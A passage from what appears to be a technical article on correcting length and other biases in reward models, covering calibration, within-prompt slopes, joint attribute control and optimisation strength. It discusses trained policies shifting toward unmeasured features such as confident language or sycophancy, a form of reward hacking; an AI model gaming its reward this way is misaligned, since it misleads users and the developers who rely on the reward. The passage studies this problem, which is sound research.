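A straight line fitted to all four original scores rises by exactly 1 point per 100 words, so subtracting it reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero. Most of that slope came from the difference between the two prompts. Within each prompt, the longer response originally scored only 0.2 points higher. After the correction it scores 0.8 points lower, so anyone choosing by score would now pick the shorter response to both prompts.

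The effect reverses if prompts with longer responses tend to get lower scores. This may have happened on the mathematics problems, since harder problems plausibly lead to longer solutions and more mistakes. On these problems, the correlation within prompts was at most 0.03 in absolute value for all four newer models before calibration, and between 0.07 and 0.15 afterward. For the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

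But a smaller correlation within prompts doesn't guarantee better choices. Removing the length direction brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero but gave the lowest win rate in the table. Calibration gave Skywork Qwen 0.6B the largest negative correlation, yet its choices improved slightly. On the mathematics problems, removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model.

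The researchers also used calibration at its default strength rather than tuning it for each reward model. They didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so they can't tell whether calibration failed because of substitution or overcorrection.

### How defenders of conditioning can respond

A developer can control several attributes together, as DIR does. In the example with length and confidence, subtracting both terms would stop training from shifting either feature. For linear corrections with fixed directions, correcting the attributes one after another gives the same result as correcting them together. But the developer has to know which attributes to include, and the policy could shift to a third feature instead. Every correction also risks removing useful information, especially for attributes such as sycophancy, which is hard to separate from helpful agreement.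 Joint control can establish, at most, that a policy has not shifted to any feature the developer measured.

The case for measuring within prompts is stronger, because that matches how best-of-64 selection and reinforcement learning use the reward. In the four-response example, a slope estimated within prompts would be 0.2 points per 100 words, and subtracting it would leave the two responses to each prompt tied. DIR applies the same principle by using differences within pairs. Measuring within prompts solves the pooling problem but does not detect a shift towards confident language.

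Developers have rarely looked for such shifts. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and finds that none reports enough to rule out substitution. Twelve show that the trained policy improved, and a developer may reasonably accept a small shift in tone if the answers are better overall.

Limiting optimisation reduces the harm from any remaining bias. In the normal-distribution example, doubling β halves every shift in the table, including the increase in confidence. It would also halve the improvement in any useful feature that the reward captures. A correction that halves the spread of the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so a corrected reward model may appear safer only because the policy has moved less. Comparing the spread of scores before and after the correction would show whether the spread had shrunk.

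A developer can also apply only part of the correction. If the full correction lowers quality but a partial one improves it, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction improves quality, the correction is removing information that the reward model needs. In the GRPO runs, the smaller penalty shortened responses by 8% without a statistically significant loss of accuracy, while the larger one shortened them by 17% and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. But each setting had only four seeds, so the smaller penalty could also have lowered accuracy by several points.
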